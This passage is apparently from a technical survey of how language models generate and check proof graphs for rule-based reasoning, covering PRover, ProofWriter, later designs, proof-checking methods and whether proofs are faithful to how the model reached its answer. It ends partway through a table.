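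Some of the correct answers were also lucky. On 30 programs with no stable model, Llama3-8B gave the correct skeptical answer, "yes", for 25 but the correct credulous answer, "no", for only 2. It had probably applied the rules forward without detecting the loop, which happens to produce "yes". An automatic text search found no mention of the lack of a stable model in any of the 25 correct skeptical answers.

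The mistakes of o4-mini are more relevant to proof graphs. Under the well-founded reading, it often correctly identified that a loop left a statement undefined, but then treated the statement as false because nothing had established it. In effect, it applied negation as failure to a case that it should have left open under the prompt's instructions.

When the prompt named no reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers on all 120 programs. They answered "yes" if the loop had at least one consistent solution and the statement held in all of them, and "cannot be determined" otherwise. In our examples, they would answer "yes" to whether Anna has a badge and "cannot be determined" to whether she is employed. None of the four readings gives this combination of answers. Someone who writes rules with loops and doesn't specify what "not" means may therefore get a sensible interpretation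 other than the one they intended.

Bao and colleagues also had the open-weight models translate the English into a formal program and left the reasoning to a solver, using 44 programs under the well-founded reading. Tools such as PrologMCP, an interface between language models and Prolog, are meant to support this approach. If we count unreadable output as wrong, accuracy rose from 59% to 95% for Qwen2.5-coder, from 45% to 77% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 48% to 70% for Llama3-8B. Much of the difficulty was therefore in applying the well-founded reading rather than in understanding the English. Translation still caused errors, however. DeepSeek-R1, for example, produced a usable program in only 38 of the 44 cases.

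Training helped less reliably. A small model, gemma-3-4b-it, went from 41% to 91% on new problems after training on reasoning that a solver had certified. On the same problems in more abstract wording, which the training had not included, it got 28 of 44 right, compared with 30 before training.

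## How does a model learn to output a proof graph?

The RuleTaker data includes gold proofs as well as answers, so a model can learn to output proof graphs from examples. The deepest dataset has about 70,000 training questions. The main design problem is how to express a graph, since a language model normally outputs text or a choice between labels. PRover breaks the graph into yes-or-no decisions about nodes and edges, while ProofWriter writes it as a line of text. Later systems mostly changed the order in which the model builds the proof, or how much of the theory it receives at each step.

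### PRover: a graph made of yes-or-no decisions

Saha and colleagues built PRover on RoBERTa, the model that Clark and colleagues had trained to answer the questions. RoBERTa reads the theory and the question together and produces a vector for each word, along with one that summarises the whole input. Three classifiers, which are small networks that turn vectors into probabilities, work from this output:

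- The answer classifier takes the summary vector and estimates how likely the statement is to be true.
- The node classifier takes a vector for each fact and rule, and one for the NAF node, and estimates how likely each is to be in the proof.
- The edge classifier does the same for each possible arrow between two nodes.

To describe an arrow from node i to node j, PRover combines the vectors of the two nodes:

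t(i, j) = [tᵢ, tⱼ, tⱼ − tᵢ]

The brackets mean that the three parts are joined end to end. The last part, the difference, changes sign if we swap i and j, which helps the classifier distinguish R4→R2 from R2→R4. The classifier learned the direction of arrows well. Among the depth-5 test questions, Saha and colleagues found only one proof whose only error was an arrow pointing the wrong way.

Training adjusts RoBERTa and the three classifiers together to reduce a single number, the loss:

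L = L(answer) + L(nodes) + L(edges)

Each term is large when a classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Minimizing the sum trains PRover to get both the answer and the graph right, but no term penalizes a mismatch between the two.

Most possible arrows could never appear in a proof. Anna's theory has seven sentences, so with the NAF node there are 8 nodes and 64 ordered pairs. During training, PRover masks the impossible arrows so they don't count towards the loss. These are arrows from a node to itself, arrows that end at a fact, and arrows that involve a node outside the gold proof. If the gold proof is the one through R4, and we treat NAF like a fact, only six arrows remain. The classifier has to learn that F3→R4, R4→R2 and NAF→R2 belong in the proof and that F3→R2, NAF→R4 and R2→R4 do not.

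When PRover answers a new question, it has no gold proof to narrow down the choice. It first fixes the nodes, keeping those that the node classifier accepts. It then chooses the arrows with an integer program, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices that satisfies a set of constraints. The program maximises this sum over all pairs of different nodes:

Σ [ φ(m, n) · e(m, n) + (1 − φ(m, n)) · (1 − e(m, n)) ]

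Here φ(m, n) is the edge classifier's probability for the arrow from m to n, and e(m, n) is 1 if the program includes the arrow and 0 if it doesn't. An arrow with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.9 to the sum if included and 0.1 if left out. Without constraints, the program would include every arrow with a probability above one half. Under the constraints, arrows can only join chosen nodes, no arrow can end at a fact, and the graph must be connected.

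Suppose PRover has correctly chosen F3, R4, R2 and NAF for Anna's discount. The edge classifier gives F3→R4 a probability of 0.9, NAF→R2 0.8, R4→R2 0.4, and the other three arrows 0.1 each. Taking only the arrows above 0.5 would leave two separate pieces, F3→R4 and NAF→R2, so the program has to add an arrow below 0.5 to connect them. Adding R4→R2 lowers the sum by 0.2, while adding any of the others lowers it by 0.8, so the program adds R4→R2 and gets the correct proof.

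The requirement that the graph be connected was rarely needed. When Saha and colleagues dropped it, only 57 of about 20,000 test proofs were disconnected. Masking during training mattered more. PRover got 81.9% of proofs right without masks or the integer program, 82.9% with the integer program but no masks, and 87.1% with both.

Proofs also took more examples to learn than answers did. With 10,000 training questions, PRover got 87% of the answers right but only 44% of the proofs. With 30,000, it got 98% of the answers and 73% of the proofs. A single missing arrow makes the whole proof count as wrong, and PRover's wrong proofs were often close to correct. On depth-5 questions, it found six of the seven arrows on average. When it chose the wrong nodes, it left some out more often than it added extra ones.

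### ProofWriter: a graph written as text

Tafjord and colleagues started from T5, a language model that takes in text and writes text. They used its largest version, which has 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with RoBERTa's few hundred million. They trained it to produce proofs in two ways.

The All-At-Once method produces the answer and the whole proof as one string. The input is the question followed by the theory, with a label on each sentence. For Anna's discount, a correct output would be "True" followed by a proof such as this one, which goes through R4:

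`# sent5@int1 & # sent7@int2 sent3 naf1 ; with int1: Anna gets a discount. ; int2: Anna is a student. ; naf1: Anna is not employed.`

T5 writes the string from left to right, and each token depends on the input and the tokens already written. There is no integer program to repair a bad graph, so the model has to learn the notation and the structure of a connected proof from examples. The answer comes first in the string, so it can't depend on the proof that follows.

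In the Iterative method, T5 receives only the theory, not the question. It writes one new conclusion that follows by a single rule, and its one-step proof. An ordinary program adds the conclusion to the theory and runs T5 again. This continues until T5 writes "None", meaning that nothing new follows. On Anna's theory, a correct run has three rounds.

| Round | Conclusions added so far | T5's output |
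|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | "Anna is a student", from F3 by R4 |
| 2 | "Anna is a student" | "Anna gets a discount", from "Anna is a student" and "Anna is not employed" by R2 |
| 3 | "Anna is a student", "Anna gets a discount" | "None" |

The program then looks for the question among the conclusions. It finds "Anna gets a discount", answers "true", and joins the two one-step proofs into a graph. For the question "Anna does not get a discount", it would find the opposite statement and answer "false" with the same proof.

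The training examples have the same form as the rounds. Anna's theory yields two conclusions, so it provides three examples: the original theory paired with "Anna is a student", the theory plus that sentence paired with "Anna gets a discount", and the theory plus both sentences paired with "None". When several conclusions are possible, Tafjord and colleagues order them randomly, except that each conclusion must come after any it depends on.

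In round 1, T5 could instead have used F1, F2 and R1. Once "Anna is a student" is in the theory, it is no longer new, so the method does not search for the second proof.

Round 2 is harder than it looks because it uses negation as failure. Suppose the theory also contained the rule "If someone is a student then they are paid". After round 1, no sentence would state that Anna is paid or employed, so a model that used only the stated facts would conclude that she gets the discount. To avoid this, T5 has to infer in advance that the new rule and R3 would together make her employed. The Iterative method got 97.6% of proofs right in the open-world data, which has no such steps, and 95.4% in the closed world. The difference may partly reflect this problem, although All-At-Once also did slightly worse in the closed world (97.2%, against 98.0% in the open world).

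The Iterative method is also wasteful, because it derives everything that follows from the theory, even what is irrelevant to the question. Theories in the deepest closed-world dataset have 9.8 conclusions on average and as many as 21. Each conclusion makes the next input longer, and T5 by default accepts only 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

### How accurate were they?

Tafjord and colleagues compared All-At-Once with PRover by training and testing both on the original dataset with depths up to 5. A result counted as correct only if the answer was right and the entire graph matched a gold proof. They ignored ProofWriter's intermediate conclusions to make the comparison fair.

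| Depth | PRover | ProofWriter, All-At-Once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 97.3% |
| 3 | 80.5% | 94.4% |
| 4 | 72.4% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 65.1% | 86.4% |
| All | 87.1% | 96.2% |

Both systems answered about 99% of the questions correctly, so nearly all the difference is in the proofs. ProofWriter is also a far larger model, so this difference doesn't show that writing a graph as text is better than classifying its parts.

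Birds-Electricity, the collection of hand-written theories, tests whether the skill carries over to new subjects and wording. None of the systems was trained on it. The table again gives the percentage of questions for which a system produced both the right answer and a correct proof.

| Test set | Questions | PRover | All-At-Once | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds 1 | 40 | 92.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
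| Birds 2 | 40 | 95.0% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Electricity 1 | 162 | 95.1% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Electricity 2 | 180 | 91.7% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Electricity 3 | 624 | 71.8% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Electricity 4 | 4,224 | 80.6% | 82.0% | 97.1% |
| All | 5,270 | 80.5% | 84.5% | 97.0% |

The last electricity set contains four fifths of the questions, so it largely determines the overall scores. All-At-Once beat PRover by 20 points on the third electricity set but by less than two on the fourth. The Iterative method's lead is more impressive because it trained only on theories from the datasets with depths up to 3, while the other two trained on the depth-5 data. One likely reason for its lead is that applying a single rule is much the same task for circuits as for the people and animals in the training data, whereas a whole proof about a circuit may have an unfamiliar shape. The Iterative method also does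 better on proofs deeper than those it trained on.

### What later designs changed

**PRobr.** PRover predicts the answer and the graph separately, so the graph can't help it find the answer. Sun and colleagues connected them in PRobr by defining one probability for an answer a and a graph together:

p(a, v, e) ∝ Φ(a) · ∏ᵢ Φᵢ(vᵢ, a) · ∏ᵢⱼ Φᵢⱼ(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ, a)

Here vᵢ is 1 if node i is in the proof, eᵢⱼ is 1 if the arrow from i to j is, and each Φ is a score from a small network for one combination of values. A score can be high for "R4 and R2 are in the proof, an arrow joins them, and the answer is true" and low for the same arrow with the answer "false". Calculating the exact probability would require adding up the scores of every possible combination. Anna's theory has 65 yes-or-no choices, which give about 37 billion billion combinations. Sun and colleagues therefore used an approximation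 in which PRobr first predicts each node and arrow separately, much as PRover does, and then predicts the answer from the text and the predicted graph. Overall proof accuracy rose only from 87.1% to 88.8%, though at depth 5 it rose from 65.1% to 72.2%. The answers improved most in difficult conditions. On Birds-Electricity, PRobr got 96.3% of answers right, ten points more than PRover, but only 79.3% of its proofs were correct, slightly fewer than PRover's.

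PRover and PRobr both decide on the whole graph at once. *Interpretable Proof Generation via Iterative Backward Reasoning* (Qu, Cao and colleagues, 2022) introduced IBR, which builds the graph one node at a time, starting from the question. In each round, IBR picks a node already in the graph and a fact, a rule or NAF to attach to it. For Anna's discount, it could attach R2 to the question, NAF to R2, R4 to R2 and F3 to R4, and then stop. Removing the question and reversing the arrows gives the usual proof graph. IBR doesn't write intermediate conclusions, which makes it much faster than an earlier step-by-step system that wrote out sub-questions. It got 93.5% of proofs right overall and 81.7% at depth 5. Since IBR uses RoBERTa, these scores suggest that most of ProofWriter's improvement over PRover doesn't require a larger model. Choosing the next fact or rule was clearly harder for IBR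 than choosing where to attach it. When IBR was given the right node to attach to in each round, 95.6% of proofs were correct, compared with 99.6% when it was given the right sentence to attach. On Birds-Electricity, 82.9% of IBR's results had both the right answer and a correct proof, only slightly more than PRover's 80.5%.

**FaiRR.** ProofWriter receives the whole theory at every step, so a sentence it doesn't cite can still influence its conclusion. *FaiRR* (Sanyal, Singh and Ren, 2022) divides each step among three separately trained models with restricted inputs. The rule selector receives the question, the facts and the rules, and picks a rule or stops. The fact selector receives the question, the facts and the chosen rule, but no other rules. The composer receives only the chosen rule and facts, and writes the conclusion. If we add the fact "Anna is not employed" to Anna's theory,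 the rule selector could choose R4, the fact selector F3, and the composer would write "Anna is a student" without receiving the question. A second round with R2 then gives the discount.

FaiRR needs the added fact because it uses the open-world assumption. Its composer couldn't carry out a negation-as-failure step anyway, because it never receives the whole theory.

Sanyal and colleagues compared FaiRR with an Iterative ProofWriter that used the same size of T5, on questions with depths up to 3. FaiRR was slightly less accurate on ordinary test questions, with 98.8% of proofs correct against 99.7%. When the researchers replaced the names in the theories with names absent from the training data, FaiRR scored 95.9% and ProofWriter 88.4%. ProofWriter sometimes drew a conclusion about the wrong person, or about someone not mentioned in the theory. Replacing the attributes instead of the names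 gave ProofWriter a small lead, 97.4% to 95.6%, so the restricted inputs did not help with every kind of change. FaiRR's most common mistake was stopping too early, which accounted for 80% of a sample of 50 errors.

**Selection-Inference.** All the systems described so far needed thousands of training examples with proofs. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) instead used prompts containing a few worked examples and left the language model's parameters unchanged. It alternates between two prompts. Given the selection prompt, the model picks sentences that together allow a useful step, such as F3 and R4. Given the inference prompt, which includes only those sentences from the theory, the model generates a conclusion that follows from them. The system adds this conclusion, "Anna is a student", to the theory and repeats the process. As in FaiRR, the recorded selections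 and conclusions form the proof, so the model does not have to write a separate graph.

### What general-purpose models achieve now

Current general-purpose models can attempt these problems without special training, and they usually write out their reasoning in prose. Most recent studies score only the final answer, so their results are not comparable with the proof scores above.

The Prolog test by Al-Negheimish and colleagues is one example. It scores answers, with some analysis of the written reasoning, and covers models released between February and April 2026. GPT-5.5 did best, with 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with it until depth 12 but was close to chance (50%) by depth 22. SWI-Prolog, an ordinary Prolog interpreter, solves even the largest of these problems in about half a second.

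Beyond depth 10, several models also increasingly answered "unprovable", even though half the queries at each depth are provable. For 97 of the 100 provable queries at depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly claimed that some necessary condition had no support. The two Qwen3.5 models instead often reached their output limit before giving an answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, used English sentences instead of Prolog. Each problem lists facts and rules with invented words and asks which of four statements follows from them. The hardest version includes "and", "or", "not" and "anyone", but no negation as failure. The researchers gave six models 30 problems at each depth from 4 to 32 and again scored only the answers. GPT-4o (2024) was close to guessing by depth 8, and DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) by depth 20. The four models trained for reasoning stayed accurate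 at greater depths, but their accuracy clearly declined after depth 12. The paper describes only Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as still above chance at depth 32. Small differences between models mean little, because each model was tested on only 30 problems per depth.

Two other recent studies, by Islam and colleagues and by Bao and colleagues, also scored answers, while a third, by Wu and colleagues, scored the proofs.

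Wang and colleagues also studied how a small general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B, learns this kind of reasoning. Before training, it correctly answered 34% of problems with depths up to 8. They then trained it in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to reproduce gold proofs written in English, which is close to what ProofWriter does. Reinforcement learning let it write any reasoning and rewarded it only for the right answer.

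| Training | Correct answers on new problems | Average on eight maths and general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Gold proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |
| Reward for right answers | 90.3% | 55.7% |

Training on gold proofs worked better for the task itself, but the model lost much of its ability on other tasks. This loss matters less for a system like PRover, which answers only one kind of question, than for a general-purpose model that should also be able to explain its answers.

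A reward for right answers could also encourage bad reasoning, so Wang and colleagues used a theorem prover to check the statements in responses that reached the right answer. After reinforcement learning, 94.6% of the statements were true given the facts and rules, and in 89.4% of the responses the earlier statements were enough to establish the final answer. For the model trained on gold proofs, the figures were 98.2% and 97.7%. Its responses were also shorter, with about 7 statements each instead of 50. A statement passes the check if it follows from the facts and rules in any way, even if it does not follow from the rule that the model gives for it.

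## How is a proof graph checked?

Most proof scores for PRover and ProofWriter come from comparing the model's graph with a gold proof, a correct proof stored in the dataset. The comparison is easy to automate, but matching the gold proof is not quite the same as being valid. A program can also test validity directly by checking each step against the theory.

### Comparison with a gold proof

Saha and colleagues scored PRover on four measures. Each is the percentage of questions for which part of the output exactly matches a gold proof.

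- Node accuracy: the set of nodes matches.
- Edge accuracy: the set of arrows matches.
- Proof accuracy: the whole graph matches.
- Full accuracy: the whole graph matches and the answer is right.

At depth 5, PRover's node accuracy was 76.0% and its edge accuracy was 65.1%, so it chose the right facts and rules but connected them wrongly for about one question in nine.

Suppose the gold proof of Anna's discount is F3→R4, R4→R2 and NAF→R2, and a model outputs these three arrows plus F3→R2. Under exact matching, the model gets credit for the nodes but scores zero for the edges and the proof, the same as if it had drawn the arrows at random. Exact matching also penalizes an extra arrow, which may be harmless, as much as a missing one, which can leave a condition unsupported. Of PRover's incorrect sets of arrows at depth 5, 35% contained every gold arrow plus some extra ones, while 21% lacked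 some gold arrows and had no extra ones.

At depth 5, PRover gets an average of six arrows out of seven right, and 65% of its proofs have every arrow right. If that average covers all the depth-5 questions, the failed proofs must lack about three arrows each, so they are further from correct than the average suggests.

A more serious problem is that a valid proof may differ from the stored one. If the dataset contained only the proof of Anna's discount through R1, a model that gave the proof through R4 would score zero on all four measures, even though its proof is valid and shorter. Saha and colleagues avoid this by accepting a match with any of a question's gold proofs. That works only if the dataset lists every proof, which is hard when a question has thousands, and it can't be applied to a newly written theory, which has no gold proofs.

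### A well-formed graph can be invalid

The constraints in PRover's integer program need no gold proof, but they concern only the graph's shape. If we remove F2 from Anna's proof through R1, three arrows remain:

F1 → R1, R1 → R2, NAF → R2

The graph is still connected and meets every constraint, but it is invalid because nothing in it establishes R1's second condition, that Anna is curious.

Here the answer is still right, and a reader could repair the proof by putting F2 back. But if the theory contained neither F2 nor F3, Anna would not be a student and would get no discount, yet PRover's constraints would still allow the same graph. They would also allow F3→R1, although R1 has nothing to do with enrollment. The constraints distinguish facts from rules but don't check what the rules require.

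### Checking every step

To check validity, a program needs the sentences in a form it can compare, such as the logical notation for R1. Templated English is easy to convert, but converting ordinary prose can introduce errors. The procedure below takes a theory, a question and a proof graph in ProofWriter's form, in which each use of a rule has its own node and conclusion. It assumes a closed world and a stratified theory.

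1. Check that the theory contains every fact and rule that the graph cites.
2. Put the nodes in an order in which every arrow points forward. If no such order exists, the proof is circular, so reject it.
3. Take the rules in that order. For each one, find a single name to replace "someone" so that every condition matches one of the rule's inputs. Put the same name into the rule's conclusion and compare it with the conclusion in the graph. Reject the proof if a condition has no matching input or the conclusions differ.
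4. For each negation-as-failure step "not S", search the whole theory for a proof of S. Reject the proof if there is one.
5. Compare the last conclusion with the question. If they are the same, the proof supports "true". If they are opposites, it supports "false". Otherwise, it proves something else.

Both of Anna's proofs pass.

| Check | Proof through R1 | Proof through R4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | F1, F2, R1 and R2 are in the theory | F3, R4 and R2 are in the theory |
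| Order | F1, F2, R1, "student", "not employed", R2, "discount" | F3, R4, "student", "not employed", R2, "discount" |
| First rule | With "Anna" for "someone", F1 and F2 match both conditions of R1 | With "Anna" for "someone", F3 matches the condition of R4 |
| Second rule | "Student" and "not employed" match both conditions of R2 | Same |
| "Anna is not employed" | Only R3 could prove that she is employed, and nothing proves that she is paid | Same |
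| Last conclusion | Same as the question, so "true" | Same as the question, so "true" |

The proof without F2 fails in step 3, because the condition "curious" has no input. Adding "Anna is paid" to the theory makes both original proofs fail in step 4.

Requiring a single name in step 3 rules out proofs that meet a rule's conditions with facts about different individuals. If F2 were "Ben is curious", R1 would still have one input about being young and one about being curious, but "someone" would have to be Anna in the first condition and Ben in the second.

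Before a program can check PRover's graphs this way, it has to work out what each rule yields, split the NAF node into separate assumptions, and separate repeated uses of the same rule, which could otherwise look circular in step 2.

Apart from looking up the cited sentences, every step except the fourth uses only the graph, so these steps are quick for a short proof even if the theory is long. Step 4 can take longer because the simplest way to show that nothing proves "Anna is employed" is to derive everything that follows from the theory, and by then the program could have answered the question itself. A language model can also do the checking, as ProofWriter does for its own steps, but its verdicts can be wrong too.

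### Valid steps and useful steps

Many models explain their answers in prose instead of a graph. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) showed that a program can also check prose reasoning if the sentences are simple enough. Their dataset, PrOntoQA, has problems with sentences such as "Wumpuses are impuses" and "Alex is a zumpus". The invented words prevent a model from relying on world knowledge, though other versions of the problems use real words. Each problem has exactly one proof, with one, three or five rule applications and no negation as failure.

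The researchers gave each model eight worked examples and then a new problem. A program translated every sentence of the model's reasoning into logic and tried to derive it from the problem and the steps already accepted. The models did not have to name the rules they used, so the program accepted a step if any rule justified it.

The program classified each step in three ways. To see how they differ, suppose Anna's theory also contains the rule "If someone is a student then they have a library card", and the gold proof of her discount is the one that uses R4.

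- **Validity.** A step is strictly valid if it follows by ordinary rule application. It is broadly valid if it needs another kind of inference, such as merging two rules into "If someone is enrolled then they have a library card". Otherwise, it is invalid.
- **Atomicity.** An atomic step applies one rule. Going straight from "Anna is enrolled" to "Anna has a library card" is valid but not atomic, because it skips "Anna is a student".
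- **Utility.** A step is misleading if it starts from the gold proof but leads away from it. "Anna is a student, so she has a library card" is perfectly valid, but it does not help to show that she gets a discount.

The best model in the study was a version of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. On five-step problems with invented words, about 93% of its steps were strictly valid. But when the rules appeared in the opposite order to the proof, its accuracy fell to chance. In most failed proofs, the model first departed from the gold proof by taking a valid but misleading step.

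One problem asked whether Alex is hot. The model correctly derived that Alex is a dumpus, and the rule "Every dumpus is not hot" would then have settled the question. Instead, the model used the rule that dumpuses are vumpuses. Two steps later it had no useful rule left, so it made one up ("Numpuses are jompuses"), and it eventually gave the wrong answer. Its first six deductions were all valid, so a score based on the share of valid steps would not have reflected its main mistake, the choice of path.

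Two attempts to improve the search made little difference. On 100 of the harder five-step problems, the model scored 56% when the researchers sampled 40 lines of reasoning and chose the most probable, and 55% when the worked examples showed how to back out of dead ends. It had scored 54.5% without either.

Saparov and He also compared proof scores with the percentage of right answers. The two agreed poorly when every step had to be atomic and strictly valid, but fairly well when the program allowed skipped steps and merged rules. The researchers concluded that right answers are a good measure of reasoning on this dataset, but that conclusion depends on their having removed a shortcut. In an early version of the problems, the property in the question appeared in only one rule, and InstructGPT could answer almost perfectly by checking whether that rule contained "not", so they added a distracting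 sentence with the opposite property. On a dataset with a similar unnoticed shortcut, right answers would be a much weaker measure of reasoning.

The utility label depends on the gold proof, which is a weakness when a problem has more than one proof. Each PrOntoQA problem has only one, so the label is safe there. In Anna's theory, a program given only the proof through R4 would not label F1 and F2 as useful, although they are.

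### Making the model name its rules

If the model has to name the rule it used for a step, a program can check the step against that rule instead of searching for any rule that would justify it. In *PCRLLM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write each step as a structured record of two premises, a conclusion and the name of the inference rule.

They used Non-Axiomatic Logic, in which statements are supported to different degrees. Each statement has a frequency f and a confidence c, which depend on the amounts of evidence for it (w⁺) and against it (w⁻):

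f = w⁺ / (w⁺ + w⁻) and c = (w⁺ + w⁻) / (w⁺ + w⁻ + 1)

If a statement has three pieces of evidence for it and one against, f is 0.75 and c is 0.8. A step is therefore correct only if both its conclusion and these numbers are right.

For each step, a reasoning engine derives the possible conclusions from the model's stated premises and compares the model's conclusion with the closest of them. A second check tests whether the first step's conclusion reappears as a premise of the next step. If the right answer is available, a third check compares it with the final conclusion. The overall score is the product of the checks' grades, so a failure at any stage lowers it.

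This grading measures similarity rather than strict validity. A conclusion can earn up to 75 points: 25 for each of the two numbers and 5 for each of five other items, including the subject and the rule. A conclusion about the wrong subject could therefore still earn 70 points if everything else matched, though the later checks would often catch the mistake.

The program also cannot trace the premises back to the problem, because the problem can express the same statement in many ways. In Anna's case, a model could state the premise "Anna is paid", apply R3 correctly and conclude that she is employed. The inference would pass even though the theory does not contain that premise. ProofWriter's sentence labels prevent this, because a program can look up each cited sentence.

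Li and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on only 100 examples each and tested them on 100 two-step problems. Even when they combined the best steps from three models, fewer than 20% of the answers counted as valid in many settings with fairly lenient thresholds. We can infer little about larger models from these results, but they show that requiring a model to name its rules does not ensure that it applies them correctly.

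### Proofs that a program can check completely

ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks for language models, uses formal notation throughout to avoid the difficulty of interpreting English. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) extended it from a 2025 conference paper in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. In some tasks the model writes a proof, and in others it checks one or restores missing parts. Most of the problems use propositional logic, in which letters stand for whole statements, and the rest use equations. The prompt explains the notation, a simple proof language called NDL.

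In NDL, R4 would become something like `(E ==> S)`, with E for "Anna is enrolled" and S for "Anna is a student". The notation has no equivalent of "someone" and no negation as failure, so "Anna is not employed" would have to be a premise. But NDL proofs can use methods that Anna's proof graphs lack, such as assuming a statement and deriving a contradiction from it. ProofGrid therefore tests harder reasoning than RuleTaker or PrOntoQA, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou consider largely solved. It does not test whether a model can understand rules in English.

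The strict version of their checker rejects any departure from the notation. The tolerant version repairs small faults, such as a missing bracket or a mix-up between the left and right halves of an "and" statement, and continues until it reaches the first substantive error. This could be a step that relies on a statement nobody has assumed or proved, or one whose conclusion differs from what the rule yields.

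The strict and tolerant checkers can give very different results. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a sound strategy for a long problem, but its proof failed the strict check because it grouped three statements joined by "and" as (p and q) and r instead of p and (q and r). Across 24 models and 400 problems, the tolerant checker's acceptance rate was 19 percentage points higher on average. The models in the middle of the ranking gained most because they often had the right idea but made small notation mistakes.

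In the checking tasks, a model reads a proof and decides whether it is correct. If it rejects the proof, it must locate the first error. The simpler task has 300 proofs, half of them faulty, with a median length of 29 steps. The harder task has another 300, with a median of about 72 steps. The steps in these harder proofs don't name an inference rule, so the model must judge whether each conclusion follows in any way from the statements the step cites.

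The table gives the percentage of correct results for six of the models. Newer ones have appeared since the study.

| Model | Writing, strict | Writing, tolerant | Checking, simpler proofs | Checking, harder proofs | Harder proofs, faulty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 | 92 | 93 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 | 92 | 84 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 94 | 90 | 76 | 67 |
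| o3 | 53 | 80 | 82 | 83 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | 23 | 2 | 2 |

The high scores for writing come from ProofGrid's easiest proof-writing task, where most problems involve only two or three letters. On a harder one, o3 scored 22%, and no model has solved the hardest tasks.

The last column is the best guide to whether a model can find errors in a long proof. Only 53 of the 300 harder proofs are faulty, so a model that accepted every proof would score 82% overall. On the faulty proofs alone, Claude Opus 4.5's score falls from 93% to 75%. With so few faulty proofs, the margin of error is around ten points, so small differences between models mean little.

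Some models made the opposite mistake and rejected correct proofs. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 of them in the harder task. Its verdicts on the faulty proofs were all correct, but it located the error in only 2% of those proofs. Verdicts alone can also hide weak checking on the simpler task. GPT-4o classified 51% of the proofs there correctly, about as many as by guessing, but scored only 23% when it also had to identify the error.

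### Steps that a model writes and then rejects

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write an invalid step in a proof but reject the same step when asked about it separately. They propose an Epistemic Stability Index (ESI) to measure such conflicts. It compares two sets of judgments by the same model, such as the steps it wrote and its verdicts on individual steps. If r is the share of judgments in the first set that conflict with a judgment in the second, the index is:

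ESI = 1 − log(1 + γr) / log(1 + γ)

The index is 1 if there are no conflicts and 0 if every judgment in the first set conflicts with one in the second. The parameter γ, normally 5, makes the first few conflicts lower the index more than later ones do. If a model rejects 10 of 100 steps it wrote, the index is 0.77 rather than the 0.90 that simple subtraction would give. If it rejects 50, the index is 0.30.

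Even the leading models were often inconsistent in this way, including on tasks where they scored well. This suggests that asking a model about each step separately could catch some of its errors. But a conflict does not show which judgment is wrong. The model may have correctly rejected a bad step it wrote, or wrongly rejected a good one, as DeepSeek-V3 might.

A high index does not show that the steps are valid either. If a model infers from F1 and R1 alone that Anna is a student, and labels the same inference valid when tested on it separately, its two outputs agree but are both wrong.

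## Does the graph show how the model reached its answer?

A proof can pass every check even if the model found its answer in some other way and produced the proof alongside it or afterwards. How much we can learn from a proof about how the model reached its answer therefore depends on how the system links the two. PRover and the two versions of ProofWriter each do this differently.

### Three ways to combine an answer and a proof

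| System | Where the answer comes from | Would editing the proof change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| PRover | A classifier that receives the theory and the question | No |
| ProofWriter, All-At-Once | Text that the model writes before the proof | No |
| ProofWriter, Iterative | A program that looks for the question among the derived conclusions | It can |

PRover predicts the answer and the graph with separate classifiers, and the answer classifier never receives the graph. Suppose PRover answers "true" to the question about Anna's discount and outputs the proof through R4. Deleting R4 from that graph would not change the answer. The answer classifier may have relied on something unrelated, such as the number of rules in the theory, while the node and edge classifiers found a valid proof. Saha and colleagues also tested a model without the node and edge classifiers, and it answered almost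 as accurately as PRover (99.2% against 99.3%).

PRover's answer was nearly always right when its proof was right, but this would be true even if the two were unrelated, since 99.3% of all its answers were right. The depth-5 questions are more informative because PRover answered 99.3% of them correctly but got only 65.1% of the proofs right. About a third of these questions therefore had a right answer and a wrong proof.

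Training on proofs can still improve the answers. When both models were trained only on depth-0 questions, PRover's answers on the full test set were 15 percentage points more accurate than RuleTaker's. The lead was 10 points after training to depth 1 and 6 points after training to depth 2. PRover's classifiers all use the same RoBERTa vectors, so learning to find proofs probably makes those vectors more useful for answering too. However, this does not show that the model used the graph to reach any particular answer.

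The All-At-Once version of ProofWriter writes "True" before the proof. Each symbol depends on the text already written, so the answer can affect the proof but not the reverse. The proof is therefore post hoc, but it may still be faithful. T5 could have applied R4 and R2 internally before it wrote "True" and then written down the same steps. It could also have guessed "True" and then found a proof to fit, and the output would look identical.

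In the Iterative version, the steps come first. If T5 had not derived "Anna gets a discount", the program would have answered "false".

Some newer systems mix these arrangements. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) prompts a general-purpose model to reason briefly in ordinary language and then list formal steps, each labeled with an inference rule. The list is easier to check than the prose. But the model may already have reached its conclusion in the prose, in which case the formal steps are a post hoc summary.

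### Right answers with wrong proofs

If a model reached its answers through the proofs it writes, the answers should get worse when the proofs do. In a 2020 experiment that bears on this, Tafjord and colleagues trained both versions of ProofWriter on questions up to depth 3 and tested them on questions up to depth 5. These depths are shallow by current standards, as Al-Negheimish and colleagues note. The experiment used T5-11B (11 billion parameters) and T5-large (770 million). The table gives the percentages of right answers and correct proofs at depth 5.

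| Model | Convention | All-At-Once, answers | All-At-Once, proofs | Iterative, answers | Iterative, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
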